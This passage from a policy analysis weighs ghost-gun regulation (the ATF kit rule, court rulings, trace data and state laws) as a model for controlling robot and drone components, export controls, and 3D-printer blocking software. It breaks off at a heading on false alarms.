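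The robot files themselves would survive a ban. Every copy of a GitHub project can include its full history, and the walking policy that an outside developer released for Asimov v1 would fit in an email attachment. Even a large vision-language-action model is only about the size of a few films.

A ban on possessing design files would do much more harm for robots than for guns, because almost everyone who has the robot files uses them lawfully. Vendors have sold thousands of SO-101 arms, and most owners probably have the software and many of the design files. A law as broad as New South Wales's would put those owners, their students and anyone who repairs the arms under suspicion. There is no documented attack with such an arm to weigh against that harm.

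New York's requirement of unlawful intent would protect most of them, but it is hard to apply to a machine that anyone may build. Making an unlicensed gun is a crime in New York, so a prosecutor can prove unlawful intent by showing that someone meant to make one. Building a quadcopter or a humanoid robot is legal, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the builder planned to hurt somebody. If the prosecutor can prove that, laws against preparing an attack may already apply, as they did to Graham.

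A file offence makes the most sense for parts with hardly any lawful use, such as a device for dropping explosives from a drone. The Australian cases suggest that police would mostly use it alongside other charges, and occasionally to stop someone early. But files for these parts are less likely to be on the mainstream sites where a government could most easily remove them. For example, the Islamic State supporter who wrote a course on building attack drones now makes readers ask for the manuals privately.

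## Did rules on gun kits and parts reduce untraceable guns?

The rules may have reduced untraceable guns, but the published figures can't show whether they did. In 2022 the US government began to treat nearly finished gun kits as guns, so sellers had to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Police still reported more untraceable guns in 2023 than in 2021, although percentage growth had slowed. California has since reported a fall. But violence was also falling, which may explain some of the change, and people could still print the parts that the rule covers.

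Companies that sell kits ship physical goods and take payment, so a government can usually find them. This gives a rule on kits a clear advantage over a ban on files.

### How kits avoided the gun laws

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to hold a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Makers must put a serial number on each gun so that police can trace a gun found at a crime scene to the shop that sold it. These duties apply only to a "firearm", which the Act defines as a weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive or can readily be converted to do so. The frame or receiver of such a weapon also counts as a firearm.

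Some companies therefore sold kits with a nearly finished frame. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, had considered some of these "80%" receivers too unfinished to be regulated. Sellers concluded that they needed no licence, records, serial numbers or background checks. Federal law also allowed buyers who could lawfully own a gun to finish the kits, because Americans may make guns for their own use without marking them.

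Hobbyists used the kits, but so did people who could not have passed a background check at a gun shop. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told GBH that if a company can sell a gun in parts "without it counting as a gun", no gun laws apply to the sale (*Ghost guns may make a comeback despite a Supreme Court ruling*, 2025).

### What the 2022 rule changed

ATF's rule, issued in April 2022, took effect that August. It extended the definition of a firearm to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and the definition of a frame or receiver to partly complete frames and receivers that a buyer can readily finish.

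| Activity | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a kit that is quick to finish | many sellers applied no checks | licence, serial number, background check and records |
| Selling raw material or an unformed block | no gun rules | no gun rules |
| A licensed dealer taking in an unmarked homemade gun | no express duty to mark it | dealer marks it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner |
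| Making a gun at home for personal use | no federal serial number | no federal serial number |

To decide what "readily" means for a product, ATF considers eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of other parts, scope of the work and feasibility. It can also consider any tools, templates, instructions or marketing that the seller supplies, so a company can't avoid the rule just by selling a rougher part with a guide that makes the work easy. ATF also cancelled its earlier decisions that particular unfinished receivers were not firearms.

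The rule could reduce untraceable guns in two ways. Some buyers would fail the background check or not attempt it. Others would buy a marked kit and build much the same gun as before, but police could trace it. Neither effect applies to someone who prints a gun from plastic filament. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) notes that ATF still tells people they may print a detectable gun for their own use and that it generally doesn't need a serial number.

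### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

Gun companies, hobbyists and others sued, arguing that the 1968 Act did not cover any kit or unfinished frame. A federal judge in Texas agreed and set the rule aside in 2023. The Fifth Circuit largely agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Gorsuch used Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit as an example in his majority opinion. The kit contained everything needed to build a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos. To fall under the Act, the kit had to be a "weapon", and it had to be able to fire, be designed to fire, or be readily convertible to fire.

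Gorsuch argued that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for something people make, and that such words usually describe a thing by its purpose. People often use them for unfinished things if the purpose is clear. A writer might ask for opinions on her new novel before she finishes it, and people still call a disassembled rifle a rifle. The Act also counts starter guns as weapons, although they need work before they can fire a projectile. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, skill or special equipment to finish than a starter gun takes to convert, so it met the second requirement too.

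The majority treated frames and receivers in much the same way. Other parts of the Act apply those words to unfinished items, and ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades. Even the rule's challengers said they did not object to that practice.

Justice Thomas reasonably objected in dissent that only finished frames and receivers counted. Congress wrote that a weapon includes something a person can readily convert, but it did not add those words to the part about frames and receivers. Thomas also denied that a box of parts was a weapon.

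The majority's decision was narrower than the vote suggests. The challengers had argued that the rule was invalid for every kit, so they lost once the Court found some kits that the Act clearly covered. A kit that lacks essential parts, or takes a specialist many hours to finish, might still fall outside the Act, which gives sellers an incentive to make their kits less complete. The rule would not close the gap entirely, but people would need more skill to use what remained of it.

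### The rule's status in 2026

The Supreme Court had interpreted the 1968 Act but not considered whether the rule was constitutional. The case went back to O'Connor, who held on 17 August 2026 that the rule was unconstitutional for two reasons.

One was vagueness. O'Connor found that a seller could not tell from the eight factors when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, and that the factors left too much to ATF's judgment. The Third Circuit had rejected a similar complaint about New Jersey's law on gun files, discussed earlier under free speech. But New Jersey's test is simpler, because it depends on whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part. ATF has to judge how easy the remaining work would be, which is a matter of degree.

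The other reason was the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Courts now test gun laws partly by looking for similar laws in American history. The government pointed to colonial rules on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those rules dealt with accidents and defective goods, whereas ATF wanted to trace guns and stop prohibited people from getting them. He also found that making guns at home was common in early America.

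The ruling has had a limited effect so far. According to CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026), the judge's order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation from the rule, and only for a few of Defense Distributed's products. The order could matter more over time, though, because new members of the foundation are protected as soon as they join.

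On 23 August the Justice Department was still considering an appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates' trust* (2026). The department had changed its position on the rule twice that April. It first asked courts to pause two lawsuits while it revised the rule, then told lawyers that the existing rule would stay, then said that a new one was coming after all. According to anonymous sources in AmmoLand News' *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), the new version would keep most of the old one but exempt some metal products. ATF said only that its legal review continued and that it would publish a proposal if changes were needed, in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May.

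A smaller change could also make tracing harder in the long run, because some guns stay in use longer than dealers would have to keep their records. The 2022 rule required licensed dealers to keep records indefinitely, but ATF has proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

The more serious threat to the kit rule may come from *United States v. Deare* (2026), a case that did not involve kits. Jeremiah Deare appealed his conviction for conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing requirement is constitutional. If courts eventually strike down that requirement, the kit rule would lose much of its purpose, since its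 main effect is to make kit sellers follow the same licensing rules as gun shops.

### State laws go further

About a third of US states ban or regulate homemade guns, according to Lieb's *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026). Eleven generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require them to have serial numbers. These laws can apply to people who make guns at home, whom the federal rule mostly doesn't cover. All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun* notes that O'Connor's decision does not strike down any of the state laws, although it could encourage challenges to those that depend on a similarly uncertain threshold.

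Colorado's 2023 law is one of the broader ones. It prohibits people from buying, selling, transferring or possessing guns, frames, receivers or parts kits without serial numbers, according to Judge Carson's (2026) summary for the Tenth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. It also restricts making frames and receivers. Gun owners and gun-rights groups sued, and a lower court refused their request to suspend the law during the case.

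On 23 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit partly reversed that refusal. All three judges agreed that the ban on making frames did not apply to these gun owners' plan to assemble parts that somebody had already made, The Gazette (2026) reported. The gun owners therefore had no standing to challenge that ban, including its application to 3D printing. But they can still seek relief from the bans on possessing and acquiring unserialised parts, according to Courthouse News' *10th Circuit gives gun lovers small win in mixed ruling*.

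The judges did not say whether a state may forbid people to print a frame. Someone who wants to print one could bring that challenge later. For now, Colorado's restriction on buying and owning parts is the part of its law most exposed to challenge, and also the closest to the federal rule.

### What the trace figures show

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. They submitted 1,629 suspected privately made guns for tracing in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the Justice Department. The seven-year total was 92,702, with links to nearly 1,700 homicides.

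In percentage terms, the number of guns police submitted each year rose fastest before the rule. It grew by an average of about 85% a year from 2017 to 2021, when it passed 19,000, and by about 20% a year over the next two years. The later growth started from a much higher base, so the average increase was roughly 4,000 guns a year in both periods.

The slowdown is also hard to interpret because the later growth covers 2022 and 2023, but the rule took effect in August 2022, about a third of the way through. If most of the later rise came in 2022 and the number then levelled off, the rule would look more effective than the average suggests. It would still be early to judge, because a gun built from a kit sold before the rule can turn up at a crime scene years later.

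Trace requests are also an imperfect count of the guns used in crime. The government told the Supreme Court that efforts to trace ghost guns had proved "almost entirely futile", so police in 2017 had little reason to submit them for tracing. More departments probably began to report ghost guns as they became a national issue, in which case the figures exaggerate the early growth. Total trace requests also rose about 5%, from 622,732 in 2022 to 654,064 in 2023, according to the ATF. A department that submits more of its guns will submit more ghost guns even if criminals use them no more often.

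Privately made guns still made up only about 4% of all trace requests in 2023. In *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article published by a gun-rights group, Weingarten (2025) puts the share at 5.4%, apparently by using a smaller total, and calculates that these guns were associated with only 1.5% of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. The true share of homicides is probably higher, because police often don't recover the weapon. Even so, a rule that removed every ghost gun would not prevent most gun crime, and some people who lost access to a kit would buy a stolen or trafficked gun instead.

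### California's decline

California reports that ghost guns among its crime guns fell 17% in 2025 and 37% since 2021. Nationally, the number police submitted rose by more than 40% between 2021 and 2023. The periods differ, but California seems to have moved in a different direction from the country.

The rules on kits could partly explain the fall in ghost guns. California has some of the strictest gun laws in the country, so sellers there faced pressure from both the state and federal governments. But violence was falling as well. *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state's gun death rate in 2024 was the lowest on record. Firearm homicides then fell 19% in 2025, slightly more than ghost guns did.

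When shootings fall, police usually recover fewer guns of every kind, so the 2025 fall in ghost guns is about what one would expect even if the rules had no effect that year. The decline since 2021 is harder to explain this way. It would be stronger evidence that the rules worked if ghost guns had also become a smaller share of all the guns police recovered, since a fall in overall violence would not by itself change that share.

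The governor's office credits both the state's gun laws and its prevention programmes. For example, California has expanded court orders that temporarily remove guns from dangerous people, and courts issued them against 1,727 people in 2024. These programmes might reduce shootings with any kind of gun, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a rule on kits.

A better test would compare states that restricted kits before August 2022 with states where the federal rule was the first real limit. If the rule worked, ghost guns' share of recovered guns should have fallen more in the second group, after allowing for old kits still in circulation. Researchers would also need to know how many ghost guns came from kits and how many from printers, but Lieb notes that the federal figures don't separate them.

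### Did makers move from kits to printers?

Some people probably switched to printing guns, because a printer can make the very component the rule controls. Samuel Levy of Everytown told Lieb that printing "really is the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns". In one case the ATF describes, investigators found printed frames, receivers and slides, and a complete, working plastic pistol. Police also say the gun used to kill the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024 was probably printed.

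Nearly a quarter of the ghost guns that New York police recovered in 2024 were printed, so most were still made in other ways more than two years after the federal rule began. Some of those were presumably built from old kits, though it's impossible to tell how many from this figure alone.

A larger printed share would not prove that people had switched from kits to printing, either. Suppose police in one city recover 90 guns made from kits and 10 printed ones, and a few years later they recover 30 and 10. The printed share has risen from 10% to 25%, but police have recovered no more printed guns than before, and the total has fallen by more than half. Showing a switch would require evidence that the number of printed guns rose faster than it would have without the rule.

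The steep rise in gun-printing cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues counted began before the US rule took effect and included countries it doesn't cover. Some American makers would therefore probably have taken up printing even if kits had stayed on open sale.

Any switch from kits to printed guns would also be incomplete. The Polymer80 kit let a beginner make a pistol in less time than a television programme lasts, whereas printing a reliable gun takes practice and a 3D printer. A rule on kits could therefore stop people who want an anonymous gun quickly, but do little to stop those willing to learn to print one. People willing to learn would have fewer options if a rule covered a robot component that nobody can make at home.

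Polymer80 has gone out of business, according to AmmoLand News. Other companies still sell kits and parts, and AmmoLand reports that they have been updating their websites and compliance systems as the rules change. The cost of marking parts and keeping records might force some small firms to close. That would make kits harder to buy, including for hobbyists who never intended to commit a crime.

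## Which part of a robot could be controlled as a gun's receiver is?

No part of a robot is as useful to a regulator as a gun's receiver. The closest equivalents are the actuators in a walking robot and the flight controller in a drone, but builders can replace both, and nearly everyone who buys them has a lawful purpose. Governments have disrupted large companies by restricting components, but there is little reason to think the same restrictions would stop a person who needs only a dozen motors.

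### Five tests for a component

A control point is a step or component that a maker cannot easily avoid and that a regulator can reach. A component makes a good control point if it passes five tests:

- The machine does not work without it, and nothing else can take its place.
- People cannot make it at home.
- Few companies make it, so a government has few firms to supervise.
- Few people buy it for harmless purposes.
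- Investigators can trace it from a finished machine back to a buyer.

A gun's receiver passes the first test. It also passes the second, though less easily now that kits and 3D printers are available. It passes the fifth because of serial numbers and sales records. It doesn't really pass the fourth, since most people who buy guns commit no crime with them. But everyone who buys a receiver wants a gun, so a government that wants to check gun buyers can do it when they buy the receiver, without affecting anyone else. Most robot parts aren't tied to a single product in this way.

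### The LeRobot Humanoid's parts list

The table gives rough scores for the main parts of Hugging Face's two-legged robot.

| Part | No substitute | Hard to make at home | Few makers | Few harmless buyers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 printed parts | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Twelve actuators | partly | partly | partly | no | possible |
| Motion sensor | partly | yes | partly | no | rarely |
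| Raspberry Pi 5 | no | yes | no, counting substitutes | no | possible |
| Motor adaptor | no | partly | no | no | rarely |
| Battery | no | yes | no | no | rarely |

The printed parts are the worst candidates, because anyone with a 3D printer and a few kilograms of plastic can make them. The computer, motion sensor and battery can't be made in a home workshop, but the same kinds of parts are used in phones, power tools and school projects, so a regulator would have to monitor much of the population to track their buyers.

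The actuators are the best candidates for this kind of control. All twelve come from the Chinese company RobStride, in four types, according to TechEBlog's *Hugging Face LeRobot Humanoid Open-Source Robot*. Each combines a motor, gears, position sensors and control electronics in one unit. But they are easy to buy. Silicon Valley Robotics Center's shop page, *Robstride RS-00 Actuator*, lists one of the four types from $185, with delivery in the United States and abroad.

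If RobStride's actuators became unavailable, a builder could make part of each actuator at home. The Berkeley humanoid's actuators combine a bought motor, a printed gearbox and a magnetic position sensor, according to humanoid.guide's *Berkeley Humanoid Lite Uses DIY Actuators to Cut Costs*. R&D World puts their cost at $136 or $188 each, depending on size, so a home-built actuator need not cost more than a bought one. Open Dynamic Robot Initiative's *Open Robot Actuator Hardware* publishes designs for other actuators and for the electronics that drive their motors.

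New actuators would have different shapes and strengths, so someone would have to redraw the printed parts around them, update the simulation and retrain the control model. But only one person has to do this work and publish the result for others to use. The designer of the FGC-9 similarly avoided regulated gun parts.

A government could respond by controlling the motor, and then the magnets inside it. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, describes a layered supply chain that runs from the robot's components to their materials and the specialised machines needed to make them. Sun found no confirmed high-volume American builder of the machines that grind small gears. Supply can be very concentrated at these levels. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now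 Expires January 10* (2026). But electric cars and wind turbines use the same magnets, so controlling them would do little to target robots in particular.

### The parts of a small drone

A drone has fewer parts than a humanoid, and most of them are cheaper.

| Part | No substitute | Hard to make at home | Few makers | Few harmless buyers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | partly | yes | no | no | rarely |
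| Flight controller | partly | partly | no | no, but most want to fly something | possible |
| Radio | no | yes | no | no | sometimes |
| Camera | no | yes | no | no | rarely |
| Onboard computer | not needed for piloted flight | yes | partly | no | possible |

The flight controller, the small circuit board that runs the autopilot, is the part most like a receiver because people who buy one usually want to build an aircraft. However, the board combines a common type of chip with a motion sensor, and a person can have one made by sending an open circuit design to a board factory. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program, also runs on some general-purpose computers. A ban on ready-made flight controllers would inconvenience beginners and push experienced builders towards parts with no obvious connection to drones.

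The radio can also be replaced, as operators have controlled Ukraine's drones through the mobile phone network and fibre-optic cables. Regulating drone motors would also affect other robots, such as the Berkeley humanoid, which uses them in its joints.

### US limits on foreign drones and robots

The United States began restricting drone components in December 2025 to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, not to stop home builders. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import or sell them. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that it will not approve, and on 22 December it added all foreign-made drones and their "critical components", including flight controllers, navigation systems, batteries and motors. It cited the risk that this equipment could enable surveillance, data theft and attacks on US territory.

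The law firm Pillsbury points out that nobody had previously defined "critical components", and the FCC's list is open-ended. CKCCS (2026), which certifies electronic equipment, reads the ban as covering only parts that emit radio energy, whether by design or as a side effect. A plain motor or battery may therefore fall outside the ban, even though the list names both.

The FCC had to narrow the ban. Within two weeks it exempted drones and parts that the military had vetted, and products that met a test for American manufacture, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). In June it also exempted toys, Shepardson reported in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (2026). The FCC's definition of a toy depends partly on components. A toy must have no brushless motors, the efficient kind in most larger drones, and no fitting for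 attachments such as a release mechanism. It also must not be able to fly for more than ten minutes or faster than 10 metres per second. So a law can use a component to help distinguish classes of machine even when that component is too common to restrict.

Drones that people already own remain legal, but TV Technology's *FCC Removes More Drones from Covered List of Banned Products* (2026) warns that owners may have trouble getting repair parts. In July the FCC also proposed stopping imports and sales of already approved drones and components from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026).

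On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) also added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Morrison Foerster summarises the definition as a robot that moves over the ground, can work at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also contain a sensor, a network connection and control software. A factory-built version of the LeRobot Humanoid would probably qualify if it had a network connection. An SO-101 arm fixed to a table would not, because it does not move over the ground.

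Unlike the drone entry, the robot entry covers whole machines and does not mention components, so an American can still import twelve actuators and print the rest. FCC rules also generally let people build up to five devices for their own use without approval, as long as they don't sell them or build them from a kit. The ban may even make home building more attractive, because files and parts remain available while the Chinese robot maker Unitree expects its future models to have trouble entering the US market (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

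The rule does indirectly press companies to use domestic actuators. To count as American, a robot must be assembled in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of its parts. Actuators make up about four-fifths of the Berkeley robot's parts cost, so a company that imported them would not meet the 65% requirement. But commercially available off-the-shelf products are exempt from that requirement.

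Since 13 October 2026, a newer FCC rule has blocked approval of certain devices if they contain "logic-bearing" components, such as processors, from companies named on the Covered List. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC barred two products within about two weeks because they contained chips from a subsidiary of Huawei. Wiley also notes that no central list tells manufacturers whose components to avoid. The two cases show that an agency can enforce a rule on components when a company has to submit a product for approval, but a person who builds a robot at home doesn't go through that process.

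Trade policy has so far produced talks rather than restrictions. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts, asking among other things whether foreigners could "weaponize" them, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025). On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared the imports a threat to national security but set no tariffs. According to Stan's *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (2026), officials have 180 days to negotiate and report back, after which the president could impose tariffs or quotas. A tariff would raise the price of parts for every builder without requiring anyone to check who the builders are.

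### Magnets, drone parts and advanced chips

China has used component controls more forcefully than any other country with a large robotics industry. Since April 2025, its exporters have needed a licence for each shipment of any of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium needed for strong magnets. That month, Elon Musk told investors that the rule had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

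Much broader controls followed in October 2025. Baskaran wrote in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) that they covered products with even trace Chinese content. China suspended them for a year after trade talks. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force.

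China has also required export licences since September 2023 for some drone engines, thermal cameras and radios. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which rationed customers to one battery per drone while it looked for new suppliers. Batteries are ordinary drone parts, but Skydio needed thousands that fitted its own models. A hobbyist who needs only one can usually choose another brand and change the printed frame to fit.

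These Chinese controls depend on supply being concentrated in China, and they give China leverage in disputes with other governments. They do little to keep robots from criminals, who can buy finished motors in small numbers. Other governments don't control the supply, so they could not easily copy this approach.

US controls on advanced chips provide the best evidence of evasion. They mainly cover data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, and the small computers in hobby robots fall far below their thresholds. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes front companies, false statements about who would use the goods, and ownership structures designed to hide the real buyer. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures over sales to an alias of a Chinese military university. Applied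 Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions, over equipment it had re-exported through South Korea.

Outright smuggling also happens. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had used false labels and paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. One case can't show what share of smuggled chips the authorities find, but it does show that smugglers will go to considerable trouble for goods far more conspicuous than robot motors.

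Enforcement is also expensive. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has requested another $215 million, according to Miller & Chevalier. Investigators can justify months of work on a shipment worth millions of dollars, but they would struggle to justify it for a few thousand dollars' worth of actuators unless they already suspected the buyer.

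### The case for actuators or onboard computers

Someone who wanted a control point anyway would probably choose actuators. A humanoid needs 20 to 30 or more, according to CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, so its builder has to place a recognisable order. Good actuators also require precise gears and motors, which limits the number of capable suppliers. Controlling actuators would also avoid the free-speech problem, because it wouldn't restrict the published files.

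Controls on powerful onboard computers would focus on a different danger, machines that can act by themselves, and would leave simple autopilots alone. A robot that must recognise things without a link to its operator needs a fairly powerful computer, and Nvidia is a leading supplier. Haller's *Bill of materials*, a parts list for a hobby robot, specifies an Nvidia Jetson with 8 GB of memory because the robot's vision software will not fit in 4 GB.

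But nearly all of these parts go into lawful products. The Open-Source Leg, a prosthetic leg that researchers can build from published plans, uses a geared actuator and a Raspberry Pi, much like the LeRobot Humanoid. A seller who saw only the order could not reliably tell the two projects apart. Industrial use is much larger. According to NAM's *New Section 232 Investigation Could Stall Investments in U.S.*, manufacturers estimated that the Commerce Department's investigation could affect about half a trillion dollars' worth of equipment and inputs.

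Controls on geared actuators and powerful onboard computers would also do little about the harm documented so far, which comes almost entirely from drones. Drones need no geared actuators, and Ukrainian targeting software already runs on cheap chips. A ground robot can do without a powerful onboard computer if its operator runs the control model on a desktop computer and sends the commands by radio. Actuator controls would mostly affect humanoids and legged robots, and no attack using one has been documented. If those machines become fast, strong and easy to arm, the case for controlling actuators will be stronger, but by then more companies will probably be making them, which would make control harder.

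The weapon is the component of an armed robot that best passes the five tests. Explosives and guns are harder to obtain than motors in most countries, have fewer harmless buyers, and are already controlled.

### Sales records and serial numbers

Lighter measures could help investigators without stopping anyone from building a robot. One is to make sellers record large orders of motors, actuators or flight controllers. A seller who had to add up related orders and ask about their purpose might have noticed the Islamic State buyer who placed twelve orders in one day.

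The threshold is hard to choose. A quadcopter needs four motors, so a rule that recorded orders of 100 or more would miss someone buying 80 to build 20 drones. A threshold of a dozen actuators would catch everyone who built a LeRobot Humanoid. If it also covered small servo motors, it would catch a teacher ordering ten SO-101 arms, which use 60 of them. Recording would be most useful against organisations that want a fleet, but a careful one would split its orders among several shops, some of them abroad.

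It might be better to ask sellers to report suspicious orders rather than all large ones. The EU requires this of companies that sell certain chemicals usable in homemade explosives. A robot-parts seller could report a buyer who refuses to explain a large order, or who wants delivery near a conflict zone. Most schools and laboratories would not be reported, but small shops would need guidance, and some would probably report customers because of their names or nationality.

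Serial numbers on flight controllers or actuators could help investigators trace self-built machines after an attack, as they already do with commercial drones. Marking a part costs a manufacturer little, and many actuators contain a chip that could also store the number. But a number identifies a buyer only if the seller recorded the sale, and a builder can grind off a marking or replace a board. Small parts may also be destroyed in an explosion.

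The burden on hobbyists and laboratories depends mainly on who has to do the paperwork. A company seeking an FCC exemption for a foreign-made robot, for example, must disclose its owners, list every component and present a funded plan to move production to the United States, which no volunteer project could do. Even a simple duty to register each transfer would be a nuisance in a university, where students move actuators from one robot to another and sell old arms second-hand. A lighter rule would require manufacturers to number the part and the first seller to keep the buyer's name for a few years, with no further duty on the people who use, repair or resell it. The records would not cover resales, but investigators could ask the first buyer where the part went.

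## Can 3D printers be made to refuse forbidden designs?

Software can probably make a 3D printer refuse copies of well-known gun parts, but it might miss altered versions and refuse harmless objects. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that would require such software in new printers, but both requirements depend on a finding that the technology works. The approach is much less promising for robots, because the shape of a robot's printed parts is almost no guide to what the robot is for.

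Legislators turned to printers because other rules left gaps. Gun files stay online after takedowns, and limits on kits don't stop people who print their own frames. But most printers come from companies that a state can identify and sue.

### The two laws

New York's requirement is part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The text, New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state without "blocking technology". This hardware, software or firmware must stop the printer from starting any job until a blueprint detection algorithm has compared the file with known gun parts and cleared it.

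The ban will begin by about May 2029 if everyone meets the deadlines. State agencies had 90 days to convene a working group of experts in printing, AI, gun regulation and other fields. The group then has a year to recommend standards, and the state's criminal justice division has nine months to turn them into rules. Selling printers without the technology becomes illegal a year after that. But if the working group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides that it is.

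California's AB 2047, which the governor approved on 26 September, relies on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards for many industries, to act first. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to set minimum requirements. The sales ban follows a year later.

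Even if ASTM has a standard ready by July 2027, California's ban might not start until mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never start. Manufacturers often help write ASTM standards, so the companies the law would regulate may have some influence over whether it takes effect.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and computer-driven machines that cut material away | 3D printers |
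| What the software must block | guns, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers, machine-gun conversion parts | guns and machine-gun conversion devices |
| Who judges feasibility | a working group of experts | the Department of Justice, from ASTM's standard |
| Manufacturer's attestation | none | optional for the department to require |
| Crime of disabling the block | none | none |
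| Special rule for open-source printers | none | none |
| Exemptions | buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general approves | printers used only for making entertainment props |

People can keep the printers they already own, but neither law exempts second-hand sales.

The penalties are limited. New York sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per product, but only for a "gun industry member", a company that deals in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun files. An ordinary printer company seems to fall outside that definition, though the attorney general could get a court order against it and people who suffered damage could sue. California's new law makes the sale unlawful but sets no penalty of its own.

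### What California removed from its bill

California's legislators had considered a much stricter bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes it as it stood in June. Every manufacturer would have had to attest, for each model, that it had installed and tested the blocking software. The Department of Justice would have published a list of compliant printers, and a company that sold any other printer could have faced a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. In the final law, the department may ask for attestations but doesn't have to.

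The June bill also made it a misdemeanour to disable the block knowingly and "with intent to manufacture firearms", so removing it to repair the printer or install different software would not have been a crime. A second offence covered selling modified printers. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an early draft would have punished those sales whatever the seller's purpose. Legislators then added an intent requirement, and later dropped both offences.

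Dropping the offence of disabling the block probably makes little difference to people who print guns, because California already bans 3D-printing a gun without a state manufacturing licence. Prosecutors can use that law once someone has made a gun, so the offence would have been useful mainly in the rare case where police could prove that someone intended to print one before any printing began.

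### How software could recognise a gun part

The usual proposal is geometric matching. An STL file, the most common format for printing, describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. Matching software can measure features of that shape, such as its proportions and the position of its holes, and compare the measurements with those of known gun parts. It can therefore recognise a part that someone has rotated or renamed. In *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

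The library of known parts limits what the software can find. New York's criminal justice division may build one from published gun files and scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer companies and software developers. The division must stop these recipients from passing the files on, since anyone who got the library would have a ready collection of gun designs. California protects developers from civil suits over gun files that they share solely to build or test blocking software.

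Somebody also has to decide how closely a design must match a forbidden one before the printer refuses it. A strict threshold catches only near-copies, so it rarely stops a harmless job but misses new and altered designs. A looser one catches more gun parts but also blocks more harmless objects, such as hooks and pipes. Matching is harder if the software receives only machine instructions, because it must first reconstruct the object from the movements of the print head.

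Vendors such as Physna, an Ohio company that develops geometric search software, are confident in the technology. Physna's Julian Chultarsky told Lieb that it "is mature, it's deployed" and ready for this use. Companies do search large catalogues of parts by shape, so the claim is credible for that use. But an engineer looking for a similar bolt can ignore a wrong match, while a printer that acts on one would refuse a legitimate job. An independent test of how often the software errs would be more informative than its success in catalogues.

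Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, but central banks make this easier by printing a recognisable pattern on the notes. Gun designers have no reason to mark their files this way.

### How many alarms would be false?

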